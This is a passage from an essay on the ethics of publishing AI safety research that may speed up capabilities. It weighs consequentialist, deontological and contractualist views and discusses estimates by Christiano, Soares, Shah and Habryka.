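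The two stories in that example do look about equally speculative. But 307th's only evidence about how other people think is the experience of arguing with them. When 307th claimed that critics of the AI companies admit, if pressed, that the companies may be reducing risk, Byrnes replied that many of them don't admit this and are very confident that the world would be better off if OpenAI had never existed. Researchers who want to publish also have biases.

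The premise also applies only when the harms and benefits are equally uncertain. If engineers have already used three similar findings to build stronger models, and no safety team has used any of them, there is more reason to expect the harm than the benefit.

How likely a researcher thinks a harm is differs from how much weight she gives it. She can correctly judge that F has a 20% chance of causing harm and still withhold it because she counts harms triple. Loss aversion, as 307th describes it, concerns the weight given to harms. Calling it a mistake requires the further assumption that only the total risk matters. Under that assumption, if the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, the extra weight makes no difference and she publishes.

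Another commenter on the essay, defending theorists who want less experimental work on alignment, argued that following their advice if they are wrong would do less harm than ignoring it if they are right. If they are wrong and people follow their advice, alignment research slows down, but capabilities research slows down even more. If they are right and people ignore them, AI speeds up in return for less useful safety work. The claim that capabilities research would slow down more looks doubtful when the people who hold back make up a large share of alignment researchers and a small share of everyone working on AI.

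### Cluelessness

This argument assumes that a researcher can at least roughly estimate what publication will do. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves starts from the fact that nobody can predict most of an action's consequences when deciding whether to take it. She divides the problem into simple and complex cases.

Conceiving a child on one day rather than the next could change history, but we have no reason to think either day would lead to a better outcome. Greaves argues that in cases like this, called simple cluelessness, we can treat the unknown effects as cancelling out. In complex cases, we do have reasons to expect large indirect effects, but some favour one option and some the other, and we can't tell how to weigh them. Greaves thinks this problem is real, and pressing for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good.

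In an interview that DiGiovanni quotes, Karnofsky describes how even alignment research could backfire. People might get excited about a new method and use it instead of another that would have worked, or the method might work well enough to make them think the problem is solved. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, argues that solving the safety problems that company leaders and politicians easily understand may also do harm. In his view, they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI while such a problem remains open, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the problems they overlook.

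Suppose the 0.005-point reduction from publishing F covers only the direct effects. If the indirect effects are a case of simple cluelessness, they cancel and the researcher still publishes. But if she thinks their expected value could reasonably be anything from a 0.030-point reduction to a 0.020-point increase, the total is between −0.035 and +0.015 points, and she can't say whether publishing makes catastrophe more or less likely.

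This differs from a tie, where a small improvement to either option would settle the choice. Doubling the direct benefit of F to 0.010 points only moves the range to between −0.040 and +0.010, so she still doesn't know whether publishing is better. The net direct benefit would have to more than quadruple before publishing was better on every reasonable estimate. She could put a single number on the indirect effects and carry on, but DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can do this for efforts to reduce AI risk without choosing arbitrarily.

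Philosophers have tried to extend the problem beyond Greaves's version. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the simple cases are a problem too. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) describes the problem without assuming that a person's probabilities are ranges. If he is right, the researcher can't avoid it just by using precise probabilities.

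### What defenders of weighing answer

One defender of weighing benefits against harms answered with an analogy. Two equally skilled teams get an hour with the rules of a board game before they play. One team studies the rules and plans, while the other throws them away and watches television. The first team can't test its plans in practice games, and some may be bad, but it is still more likely to win. He argued that most safety research has a similarly low standard to meet, because the alternative is for nobody to think about the dangers in advance.

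His opponent, who feared that alignment research might lead to futures with enormous suffering, replied that the example applies to thinking but not to publishing. Private research is mostly harmless, but a published idea reaches people with other values and plans. This is a good reply, because the team in the example studies the rules without sharing its notes with its rivals.

The defender then divided publications into two groups. Those in the first would help on some reasonable views and do no harm on any, so researchers can publish them without solving the problem of cluelessness. Those in the second would help on some views and do harm on others, so he suggested looking for ways to remove the danger and keep the benefit. He put most technical safety research in the first group, while his opponent put almost all of it in the second. Neither had counted, so the argument shifted from cluelessness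 to particular papers.

He also proposed a test for uncertain dangers. If a project has a clear and specific benefit, he would drop it only if a serious search found a comparably clear and specific danger. Finding F passes this test if the only worry is that something unspecified might go wrong, but it may not pass if someone can name the engineers who would use it and what they would build.

Another answer is that the effects we know about are a guide to those we don't. Schmied has some sympathy for this view and defended a version of it. DiGiovanni replied that the known effects are a tiny and biased sample. Schmied thought people know enough to make reasonable guesses, and the exchange ended there.

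Karnofsky accepts much of the uncertainty and works on AI safety anyway. He puts the odds that such work does good overall at worse than 51 to 49, and thinks they get closer to even as one learns of more considerations. Schmied puts the chance that AI safety has done more good than harm so far at about 60%, but says that new arguments could easily change his mind.

A small edge can justify a lot of work when the stakes are high. If the good and bad outcomes are equally large, a 51% chance of the good one gives an expected gain of 2% of that size, and 2% of a very large benefit is still large. But if the harm would be larger than the benefit, the expected gain can become an expected loss. With the effect sizes of finding F and a 51% chance of helping, publishing raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.00225 points on average. Karnofsky and Schmied were judging broad efforts, so their figures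 don't transfer to a single paper, but the figures do suggest that the 80% in the example is generous for a finding that nobody knows anything special about.

Cluelessness is no reason to prefer the harm-avoidance rule. As Greaves notes, it is "just as bad for other (plausible) theories", because any plausible theory gives some importance to consequences. If a researcher can't tell whether publishing F would make a catastrophe more likely, she can't tell whether withholding it would either. She could decide to count only the harms she can foresee, but then someone who weighs benefits against harms can also count only the foreseeable ones, and F's benefits again outweigh its harms.

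### Almost everything has some bad effect

The evaluations group ARC Evals tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could act on its own. The published account may have helped inspire AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work through a task without supervision. One participant in a discussion of such side effects guessed that this had sped up development by a few weeks at most, because other people were already building similar software, and that the testing had done far more good than harm. If work this protective has a capability externality, the strict harm-avoidance rule leaves very little that safety researchers can do. A commenter on 307th's essay took the logic further and concluded that anyone worried about AI should quit their job, avoid the global economy and live as a hermit.

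Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI company, called it "extremely weird" to refuse an action because it has any negative effect. Shah granted that someone who held that principle should never do work that advances capabilities, but he asked the person he was arguing with why, in that case, they had joined OpenAI. They replied that they hadn't meant anything so strong. Their view also weighed benefits against harms, since they thought that the benefit of drawing out a model's hidden abilities early was usually much smaller than the harm from lost time, and that proposals to do so deserved extra scrutiny.

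Other people whom 307th presents as advocates of withdrawal also stop short of the strict rule. Nate Soares of MIRI asked people to stop advancing capabilities for their own sake, but explicitly exempted advances that are a regrettable side effect of alignment research. Two authors at Convergence Analysis, a research group, advised people who study the insides of AI models to choose safer topics or share results selectively to make their research "net positive", which requires counting its benefits.

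The fourth premise is therefore an argument only against a rule that almost nobody defends. A researcher who tolerates a small chance of harm, or who gives harms twice the weight of benefits, can accept that nearly all work has some bad effect and still publish most of it. An argument against her position would have to show that her limit on risk is too low or that she gives harms too much weight, and the four premises don't address either point.

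The four premises also leave open who should do the weighing. A researcher might accept that publishing is right when it lowers the total risk, but distrust her own estimates so much that she follows a simple cautious rule in practice. The premises don't imply that publishing is usually the better choice either. They do establish that someone who aims to lower the total risk can't call withholding F the safe choice until she has estimated the harm that withholding it could cause. Someone who cares more about not causing a catastrophe herself than about lowering the total risk can accept all four premises and still withhold F.

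## Causing harm and failing to prevent it

A researcher might refuse to risk causing a catastrophe herself, even when that leaves the total risk slightly higher. Most people make a similar distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it in ordinary life, and many philosophers defend it, though she may seem to care too much about avoiding personal guilt. Consequentialists judge actions only by their outcomes, so for them causing a harm is no worse than failing to prevent an equal one. Deontologists think some actions are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome, and harming people is usually one of them.

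### Doing, allowing and constraints

The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver hurrying to a beach to save five people from the incoming tide. The only track that will get him there in time is narrow, and a woman walking on it can't get out of his way. Most people think he must stop and let the five drown rather than drive over her.

In *The paralysis argument* (2019), MacAskill and Mogensen use this case to separate two principles. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm. The doctrine doesn't fully explain the case, because by driving on he would also actively help five people. They therefore add, following the philosopher Shelly Kagan, that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for doing an equal amount of good. Publishing finding F could do harm or good, so both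 principles matter here.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* begins with a challenge from James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks Jones is as bad as Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn answered that killing needs a much stronger justification than letting die. Smith and Jones have no justification, so they may still be equally bad. Our researcher does have a good reason to publish F, but Quinn's view implies that it must be stronger than any reason she would need to justify withholding it.

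A constraint is stricter. Portmore defines it in *Consequentializing Constraints* as forbidding you to perform one act of a given type even to stop two or more other people from each doing something comparable. A constraint against publishing dangerous findings would forbid a researcher to publish one even if doing so would stop two rival teams from each publishing one just as dangerous. Many deontologists allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough. For example, you may not kill one person to save three, but may kill one to save billions (*deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, Effective Altruism Forum).

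Giving harms extra weight made no difference to the decision about F once the only outcomes were catastrophe and no catastrophe. But a deontologist can distinguish a catastrophe she causes from one that would have happened anyway. Publishing F gives our researcher a 0.003% chance of causing one. If she counts that w times as heavily as a catastrophe she fails to prevent, publishing is again better only if w is below 8/3, or about 2.7. Anyone who thinks Foot's driver must stop counts a death the driver would cause more than five times as heavily as one he would allow. If our researcher uses that weight, she must withhold F.

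### Other people's choices

A researcher who publishes F doesn't build the dangerous AI. Somebody else has to read F, use it to make a stronger system and run that system. Quinn suggested an exception for remote harms that are "more directly traceable to the wrongful agency of persons more immediately concerned".

MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case in which you are an arms trader. A dictator wants to buy weapons from you to use against civilians, and if you refuse, a less scrupulous competitor will sell them instead. MacAskill and Mogensen think you should still refuse, which is hard to explain unless selling the weapons would make you a party to the killing.

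Unlike an arms trader, who knows who the customer is and what the weapons are for, the researcher who publishes F offers the same paper to everyone and expects it to do more good than harm. But Quinn's exception doesn't fit her case well either, because the engineers who use F may do nothing wrong. They may only want a cheaper model. Their choices make the harm less likely, but the 20% estimate already allows for that, so discounting the harm again because it depends on other people's choices would be double counting.

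The "someone else will do it" argument works differently for a deontologist. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have tortured the prisoner to death in exactly the same way, but that makes Franz no less guilty.

If there is a 60% chance that another team publishes F anyway, publishing still has the higher expected value, but by a smaller margin. Withholding F can be the better choice for a researcher who gives extra weight to harm she takes part in. If she multiplies that harm by w, publishing is worth 0.008 − 0.003w to her. If she withholds F, the other team's possible publication still has an expected net benefit of 0.6 × (0.008 − 0.003) = 0.003, and she has no part in the harm. Publishing is therefore better only if w is below 5/3, or about 1.7. If the other team were certain to publish,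 any extra weight would rule out publishing, as in the arms trader's case.

The people at risk haven't consented either. Racing drivers agree to the dangers of the track, but nobody can ask eight billion people about F. Requiring everyone's actual consent would also forbid ordinary traffic and power stations, so people who take consent seriously often ask instead what each person would have reason to accept.

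### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a strong constraint against causing harm would forbid far more than publishing F. They start with the example of a drive to the supermarket for milk. The drive slightly delays other motorists, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is conceived. Everything that child goes on to do, including affecting later conceptions, depends partly on the drive.

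The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. The shopper's trip for milk will therefore eventually cause some people to die young and save others from dying young. The shopper has no reason to expect more deaths than lives saved, but a deontologist can't treat the two as cancelling out, because on that view causing a death counts for more than saving a life.

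"The Paralysis Argument" compares driving to the shop for milk to shaking a box that contains a pair of magic dice. You earn a dollar for shaking the box, but a low roll saves someone's life and a high roll kills someone. Standard deontological views forbid shaking the box, and the drive is much the same gamble, because it can also cause some deaths and prevent others. If the driver had stayed at home, people would still have died in accidents, but the driver would only have allowed those deaths. The paper concludes that, on these views, we should all do as little as possible.

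MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the reasons for doing good yourself aren't stronger than the reasons for letting others do it, so doing good has no special importance to balance that of doing harm. In their example, you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five people you can't reach. Clearly you should let the five be saved.

They think the absurd conclusion that everyone should sit still shows that something is wrong with the usual constraints. Withholding F would not avoid the problem, because the researcher would still have to drive home.

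One reply, suggested by James Lenman's view, is that we can ignore effects nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what counts as foreseeable. If we could ignore every chance below some fixed level, we would be allowed to press a button whose chance of killing a million people was just under that level. For the same reason, our researcher can't dismiss a 0.003% chance of causing a catastrophe just because it is small.

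You can do harm through a long and tangled chain of causes. Suppose a stage magician's box has millions of hidden mechanisms inside. If you press the button on top and a member of the audience dies as a result, you have killed that person, however little you know about what happened in between. This counts against another reply, that the chain of causes is too long and tangled for the shopper to count as doing harm.

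A third reply is that a person can also do harm by keeping still. If an earthquake throws you onto someone's chest and you stay there until she suffocates, you have done more than allow her to die. MacAskill and Mogensen concede that they aren't sure their argument requires immobility, but they expect whatever it does require to be nearly as bad.

They prefer a fourth reply, that a deontologist could permit actions meant to improve the very long-term future. The benefit of getting a carton of milk is trivial compared with the unforeseeable effects of fetching it, but someone trying to prevent human extinction is aiming at a benefit as large as such effects. This would permit publishing F to make a catastrophe less likely, but almost everything else the researcher does would also have to be aimed at improving the very long-term future.

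Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores a less demanding view, on which the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing it only when an action raises somebody's risk of harm, judged before the outcome is known. The constraint still applies to driving over the woman on the track, which greatly raises her risk, but not to buying milk, which raises nobody's risk as far as anyone can tell. This seems the best of these replies, because it explains what is wrong in Foot's case without forbidding ordinary activities.

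However, MacAskill and Mogensen had already rejected a similar idea because of a case from Frances Kamm. In it, a town considers buying an ambulance that cannot brake for a pedestrian whenever running her over would save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong to buy it.

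Many people will share that intuition, but it may depend on the special brakes, which make the ambulance kill one person for the sake of others. Few people object when towns buy ordinary ambulances, knowing that one may someday hit someone on the way to hospital. F is more like an ordinary ambulance, because any harm it did would be a side effect and not the means of saving anyone.

### Each person's prospects

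In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) argues that imposing some risks is justified because they improve each person's prospects. Contractualism is the view that an action is right if we can justify it to every individual it affects, so a large total benefit isn't enough.

In one of Johann Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of two vaccines. The first saves all of them but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so we should expect about a thousand deaths.

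Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, illustrates Frick's reasoning with numbers. Suppose life in full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine, which is certain to leave a child alive with a paralysed leg, is worth 8. The second, which gives a child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Someone who cared only about one child would choose the second vaccine for that child, whichever child it was, so we can tell each of them that we did what was best for them.

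Frick rejects a third vaccine, which would cure 999,000 children but is certain to fail for a thousand whose names we know. About as many children would die as with the second vaccine, but we couldn't tell those thousand that we had acted in their interest.

If a catastrophe would kill everyone, publishing F lowers each person's chance of dying in it from 10% to 9.995%, so people who live with that risk have reason to accept publication in advance. *replacing unfortunate norms*, a post defending utilitarianism, argues more generally that people who don't yet know their own circumstances have reason to want others to follow utilitarian rules successfully, because they can expect to be better off if others do. The word "successfully" matters because a researcher who overestimates how useful her findings are may make everyone's prospects worse.

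F may not improve everyone's prospects. If F does harm by bringing powerful AI sooner, a 90-year-old woman might die in a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened after her death. If publishing raises her chance of dying this way by 0.001 percentage points, and she would otherwise have lived five more years, she loses about 26 minutes of life on average. A child with 75 years left, whose risk falls by 0.005 percentage points, gains about 33 hours on average.

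Unruh's exemption no longer strictly applies, because one person's risk has gone up. But on Frick's account, we compare the strength of each person's claim, and the child's is 75 times as strong.

Korbinian Rüger objects that Frick's account depends too much on whether we know who will lose. Suppose we test the children for the third vaccine and find that it will fail for a thousand of them, but a computer failure destroys the list of their names. Each child now has a 99.9% chance of a cure, so Frick's account permits the vaccine. Rüger thinks nothing important has changed, because the vaccine will still fail for the same thousand children.

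In another of Frick's cases, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at the one weak box, killing Zeta inside it, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfiguring injuries that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. You should save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's account then favours letting him kill the person in the weak box.

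I think Rüger is right that Zeta shouldn't lose her life because the glass was painted over. But nobody is in Zeta's position if F leads to a catastrophe that kills everyone, because the people who could lose are also the people who could gain.

### When some people gain and others lose

We can keep the numbers from F but apply them to people instead of probabilities. A finding might help the newest AI systems resist attacks but also show attackers how to break into older ones. Publishing it would lower the chance of dying by 0.010 percentage points for the 80% of people who rely on new systems and raise it by 0.015 points for the 20% who rely on old ones. On average, the chance of dying would still fall by 0.005 points.

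In a world of eight billion people, that means 640,000 fewer expected deaths in the first group and 240,000 more in the second. A researcher who judges by expected value would publish the research, but on Frick's account she should withhold it, because someone in the second group has more to lose from publication than anyone in the first has to gain.

Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from the idea that everyone has a prima facie moral right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. Hansson argues that a larger total benefit isn't enough to override this right. The exposure must be part of a fair exchange of risks and benefits that is to the advantage of the person at risk. For example, motorists endanger one another, but each of them also benefits from being allowed to drive.

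People with old systems would take on a risk for other people's benefit and get nothing back. The researcher could make this fairer by arranging repairs for their systems before she publishes. She might also argue that they will benefit from other safety papers, but she would need to check that this is true, because the same people could lose every time.

Compensating victims afterwards is another possible solution, but it would be hard even to find the victims of published research. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* criticises views like Frick's because they can't explain why victims of useful but risky activities should receive reasonable compensation.

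In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines three chemicals that each give cancer to five extra people in every thousand exposed. The first causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone else gets, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the leukaemia rate from 1.0% to 1.5%, so researchers can detect the increase but can't tell which cases the chemical caused. The third raises the lung cancer rate from 10.0% to 10.5%, an increase researchers can't distinguish from chance. Hansson argues that we should care about effects even when they are too small to detect.

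The harm from a safety paper will often be like the harm from the third chemical. If someone dies in an attack years later, probably no one will be able to prove that the attackers needed the paper. So the researcher has to make the exchange fair before she publishes.

### Which arguments for deontology apply to F

Paul Christiano objected to the proposal that safety researchers should minimize capability externalities. He said he wasn't much of an ends-justify-the-means person, but that the proposal applied deontology where "most of the good arguments for deontology don't apply". Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, also suspects that objections to publishing are deontological. Christiano didn't list the arguments he meant, but some candidates are obvious.

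One argument is that people aren't tools for other people's purposes. Quinn argued that if others may do whatever they like with your body whenever the total benefit is large enough, it doesn't really belong to you. Publishing F doesn't use anyone in this way. A second argument is that a benefit to one person doesn't make up for a harm to someone else. This is a serious objection to publishing the finding about old and new systems, but it hardly applies to F. A third is that we need to be able to trust one another not to lie, steal or break promises whenever doing so seems to bring more benefit than harm. Publishing F breaks no promise, and publication is normal in machine learning.

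On these three arguments, Christiano is right about F, but two others do apply. Samuel Scheffler argues that we can't hold ourselves and each other responsible without giving what we do special importance over what we merely allow. His argument is a good reason for a researcher to investigate how others could misuse F before she publishes it, but it doesn't establish how much extra weight she should give the harm.

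The other argument is that people tend to calculate in their own favour, so they need rules. Researchers build careers on publications, which gives our researcher a reason to doubt her 80% estimate and perhaps to follow a cautious rule in practice. But the argument doesn't show that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal one.

So if the numbers for F are roughly right, someone who accepts constraints should publish it, but only after making a reasonable effort to find out who would bear the harm. She shouldn't rely on the excuse that another team would have published anyway. If she finds a group whose risk would rise substantially for other people's benefit, she should hold F back until she can make the exchange fair, even if publishing would lower the total risk.

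She could still withhold F on the grounds that a catastrophe she causes is more than 2.7 times as bad as one she fails to prevent. But a constraint against causing harm is supposed to protect other people, and publishing would make nearly all of them slightly safer.

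## How large the benefits and harms are

The numbers for finding F were invented. For real safety work, the most detailed public estimates come from Paul Christiano, and most of them date from around the beginning of 2023. In one exchange, Dan Hendrycks treated the ratio of safety progress to capabilities progress as the thing to improve. Christiano preferred to subtract:

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of timelines

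X is an exchange rate. It is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for one unit of acceleration.

Suppose one project produces 1 unit of safety progress and no capabilities progress, and another produces 10 units of safety progress and 1 unit of capabilities progress. A unit of either takes about the same labour to discover. The first project has the better ratio of safety to capabilities. If a unit of capabilities progress does as much harm as X units of safety progress do good, the first project has a net benefit of 1 and the second has a net benefit of 10 − X, so the second is better if X is below 9. Christiano preferred the second.

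### Christiano's estimate

Christiano put numbers on this in a 2023 comment on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. He used three factors:

- A is the number of researchers working to prevent an AI catastrophe, as a share of all AI researchers. He took 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines such work.
- B is how much these researchers advance capabilities if they ignore side effects, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
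- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

If all the safety researchers work for a month, safety research advances by a month and capabilities advance by an extra A × B months. Each of those extra months does C times as much harm as a month of safety research does good. The harm, as a share of the benefit, is therefore

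A × B × C = 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 1%, or 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 10%.

C is well above 1 because if AI arrives a month sooner, governments and everyone else preparing for it lose a month, not just safety researchers. A value of 10 means that safety research makes up about a tenth of all useful preparation.

X equals C when measured in months, but it is much smaller when measured in labour, because a month of progress for the whole capabilities field takes 10 to 100 times as much labour as a month of safety progress. X is then A × C, or between 0.1 and 1, far below the 9 that would have favoured the project without side effects.

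Christiano thought most corrections would lower the result. Safety research counted as only a tenth of the preparation, but he had treated capabilities research as the only thing that shortens timelines. He put its real share below 30%, with the rest coming from things like better hardware, experience with products and newly trained people. He personally estimated the harm at about 1% of the value of safety work.

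He reached a similar conclusion about the speed of AI progress. He expected that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. He guessed that even adding 10% more people to capabilities research would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers get in one another's way and progress also depends on computing power.

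### The dispute over B

Christiano thought that other people worried about AI would put B nearer 100%, and that for "good alignment work" some would put it at 10, meaning that safety researchers advance capabilities ten times as much as they would by trying to. With C at 10, these values give the following harms as a share of the benefit:

| B | A = 1% | A = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
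| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

At 100%, safety work does as much harm as good. Multiplying every figure by 0.3, to allow for hardware and the other causes of progress, still gives 30% to 300% when B is 10.

There is an argument for a value above 1, although it sounds absurd. One of Christiano's critics thought that people worried about AI were unusually good at picturing a general intelligence, and so had more interesting ideas than making the same models bigger. The critic's main example was Christiano's early work on training models with human ratings (RLHF). Christiano replied that capabilities researchers also have plenty of clever ideas, and that the field's persistent mistake was to value such ideas over spending money on larger models. He thought that where people worried about AI had sped up AI progress, they had mostly done so by deliberately correcting this mistake,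 especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

B also depends on what counts as a capability. Hendrycks pointed out that making an image classifier more resistant to attack tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary images, so this work doesn't advance general capabilities as a side effect. Christiano answered that unreliability keeps companies from using AI in many products, so making real systems more reliable makes AI more valuable. Both can be right about the same paper, since it might not teach anyone how to build a more intelligent model but still attract investment that pays for one.

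These figures are averages, but a publication decision concerns a single finding. B could average 10% across a hundred papers if ninety-nine did nothing for capabilities and one advanced them ten times as much as ordinary capabilities work does. Christiano accepted that the facts of a particular case could overturn his estimate, but complained that people who worried about capability externalities rarely looked at those facts. Hendrycks thought researchers were too biased to make such estimates case by case.

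### What it costs to avoid topics

Christiano also estimated that avoiding 30% of the possible topics in safety research out of caution would reduce its output by much more than 30%, and would be at least two to four times as bad as scaling down work on every topic. One reason he gave was diminishing returns, since researchers who crowd into the remaining topics would duplicate one another's work.

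Diminishing returns alone don't support such a large figure. If ten topics are equally useful and independent, and researchers move from three of them to the other seven, those seven still produce 70% of the old output. The extra researchers add something even with diminishing returns, so the loss is below 30%. It exceeds 30% only if the topics depend on one another or the abandoned ones were the most useful.

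Christiano expected the field to make progress by solving problems that people already have with AI, and solutions to those problems also make better products. He thought researchers who avoid such work give up the realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

If capability externalities reduce the value of safety work by only 1% to 10%, avoiding topics that speed up AI would do more harm than good, even if avoiding them lost only 30% of that value. Avoiding them could be worthwhile only if the externalities reduced the value by at least 30%, which requires a B of 0.3 when A is 10%, or 3 when A is 1%. Christiano still thought researchers should prefer topics that speed up AI less when everything else is equal.

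Some of Christiano's opponents doubted the benefits more than they feared the harms. They argued that if a supposed safety project doesn't make anyone safer, even a tiny acceleration of AI progress makes it harmful on balance. Christiano replied that in that case the side effects are a distraction, because the project wouldn't be worth doing even without them.

### Soares's serial-time model

Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in *A note about differential technological development* that he occasionally heard researchers call their work good on balance because it advanced alignment more than capabilities. He thought most such work did more harm than good, because its benefits and harms used up different resources.

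His toy model assumes that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of these, for example 180 people working for five years. The other 100 consist of four tasks that different people can work on at the same time, but each task takes 25 years however many people join in.

If powerful AI is 26 years away and some tasks need 25 years, there is one year to spare. Soares calls losing two years "a death sentence". A project that brings powerful AI two years closer leaves only 24 years for those tasks, even if it supplies all 900 years of shareable work.

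The result depends on two numbers, the serial time that alignment needs (S) and the time until powerful AI (T). Losing a years is fatal when T is at least S but less than S + a. Outside that range, the loss makes no difference to the serial tasks, as these examples with a loss of two years show:

| S (years) | T (years) | Time left after the loss | Effect on the serial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 38 | none, they still finish |
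| 25 | 26 | 24 | fatal |
| 25 | 20 | 18 | none, they were already too late |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | none, they still finish |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | fatal |

Nobody knows S or T, so a researcher has to estimate the probability that her work will use up the last of the spare time. Suppose the spare time, T − S, is equally likely to be anywhere from −4 to 36 years, and that catastrophe happens if and only if the serial tasks are late. The probability of catastrophe is then 4/40, or 10%. Losing two years raises it to 6/40, or 15%, and losing one week raises it by about 0.05 percentage points.

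On these invented figures, the harmful outcome of publishing finding F, a rise of 0.015 points, corresponds to losing a little over two days. Once S and T are uncertain, Soares's model gives an amount of harm per week lost rather than an absolute prohibition, and someone can weigh that harm against the benefits, as Christiano does. The harm per week is large if the spare time is probably close to zero, and small if the spare time is probably large or if alignment will be far too late anyway.

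A finding might also shorten the serial tasks. If it cuts S by three years and T by two, there is one more year to spare. Soares was more supportive of theoretical research for this sort of reason, even though it might also advance capabilities. His support depended on the researchers not publishing any large advance that was especially likely to shorten timelines.

### How much alignment work is serial

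Soares's best argument that alignment needs serial time comes from the history of mathematics and physics. He argued that a field often begins with slightly wrong concepts, and that finding better ones takes a new generation, trained in the old concepts but young enough to abandon them. If alignment needs three such rounds, even a large field can't complete them in five years. By contrast, he thought many people could study the behaviour of existing AI systems in parallel.

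One commenter objected that all of Soares's examples came from theory, and that engineers can divide work among themselves much more easily, as the speed of wartime technological progress suggests. A defender of the model answered that alignment wasn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knew what solving it would involve even in principle. Christiano disagreed that alignment was the more serial of the two kinds of research, and complained that Soares had given no real evidence for it.

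Another reader asked whether building powerful AI also involves serial tasks. If it does, a safety paper that helps only with capabilities work that can be divided among researchers won't bring powerful AI much closer, because the serial tasks will still take as long as before. The model has a serious gap here because it treats every capability externality as lost time.

In another reply, a commenter argued that alignment doesn't have to be finished before powerful AI arrives. Researchers might learn to align the next generation of systems just well enough to use them to align the generation after. The commenter called this "alignment escape velocity". It depends on safety methods staying ahead of capabilities at every step, which the commenter thought would probably require an agreement not to build systems that nobody yet knows how to align.

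### Whether small speed-ups grow

If every week matters, the effect of speeding up AI progress by a week depends on whether that speed-up grows over time. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argued that it does, because AI progress compounds. One of its authors gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. At 20% growth a year, this becomes about $12.4 billion after ten years.

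Rohin Shah replied that if capabilities grow exponentially, there is no benefit to thinking about compounding, and it is enough to ask how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. Suppose total investment is $20 billion when the extra $2 billion arrives. The field is now 10% ahead, and at 20% annual growth it would have grown that much in about six months anyway. Ten years later, the extra $2 billion has grown to $12.4 billion and the original $20 billion to about $124 billion. The extra is still 10% of the original total, so the field is still about six months ahead.

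Shah is right about exponential growth, but real progress may follow another pattern. An early speed-up gets larger if each advance raises the rate of growth itself, and fades if progress follows an underlying trend that individual discoveries barely affect. Someone from AI Impacts, a research group, reported that in a small set of data on AI and other technologies, large advances didn't seem to change the rate of later progress. He called the work "super preliminary", so it is only weak evidence that speed-ups don't grow.

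### RLHF and ChatGPT

The most detailed argument about a single case concerned RLHF. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Christiano defended having worked on it at OpenAI. OpenAI had since used the method in ChatGPT, released about two months before his defence. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect equalled about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

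At first Christiano found the $10 billion unreasonable, but he and Habryka had different totals in mind. Habryka was counting all investment in AI, including spending inside large companies, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised this total by 2% to 5%. He guessed that such a rise would bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI between one and four weeks closer.

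Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly into building general AI than most investment did, and would therefore shorten timelines three to five times as much. Applying only that multiplier to Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks gives 3 to 20 weeks. Habryka also thought ChatGPT might have made competition much worse. He worried that governments would find it harder to regulate AI with Google and Microsoft both committed to it.

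They also disagreed about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano thought the public had underestimated language models and would soon have realized it anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 came out, so ChatGPT only made the excitement come sooner. Habryka thought more depended on particular events. He noted that the only other company focused on capabilities that had built its own system for RLHF was Anthropic, whose staff largely came from OpenAI.

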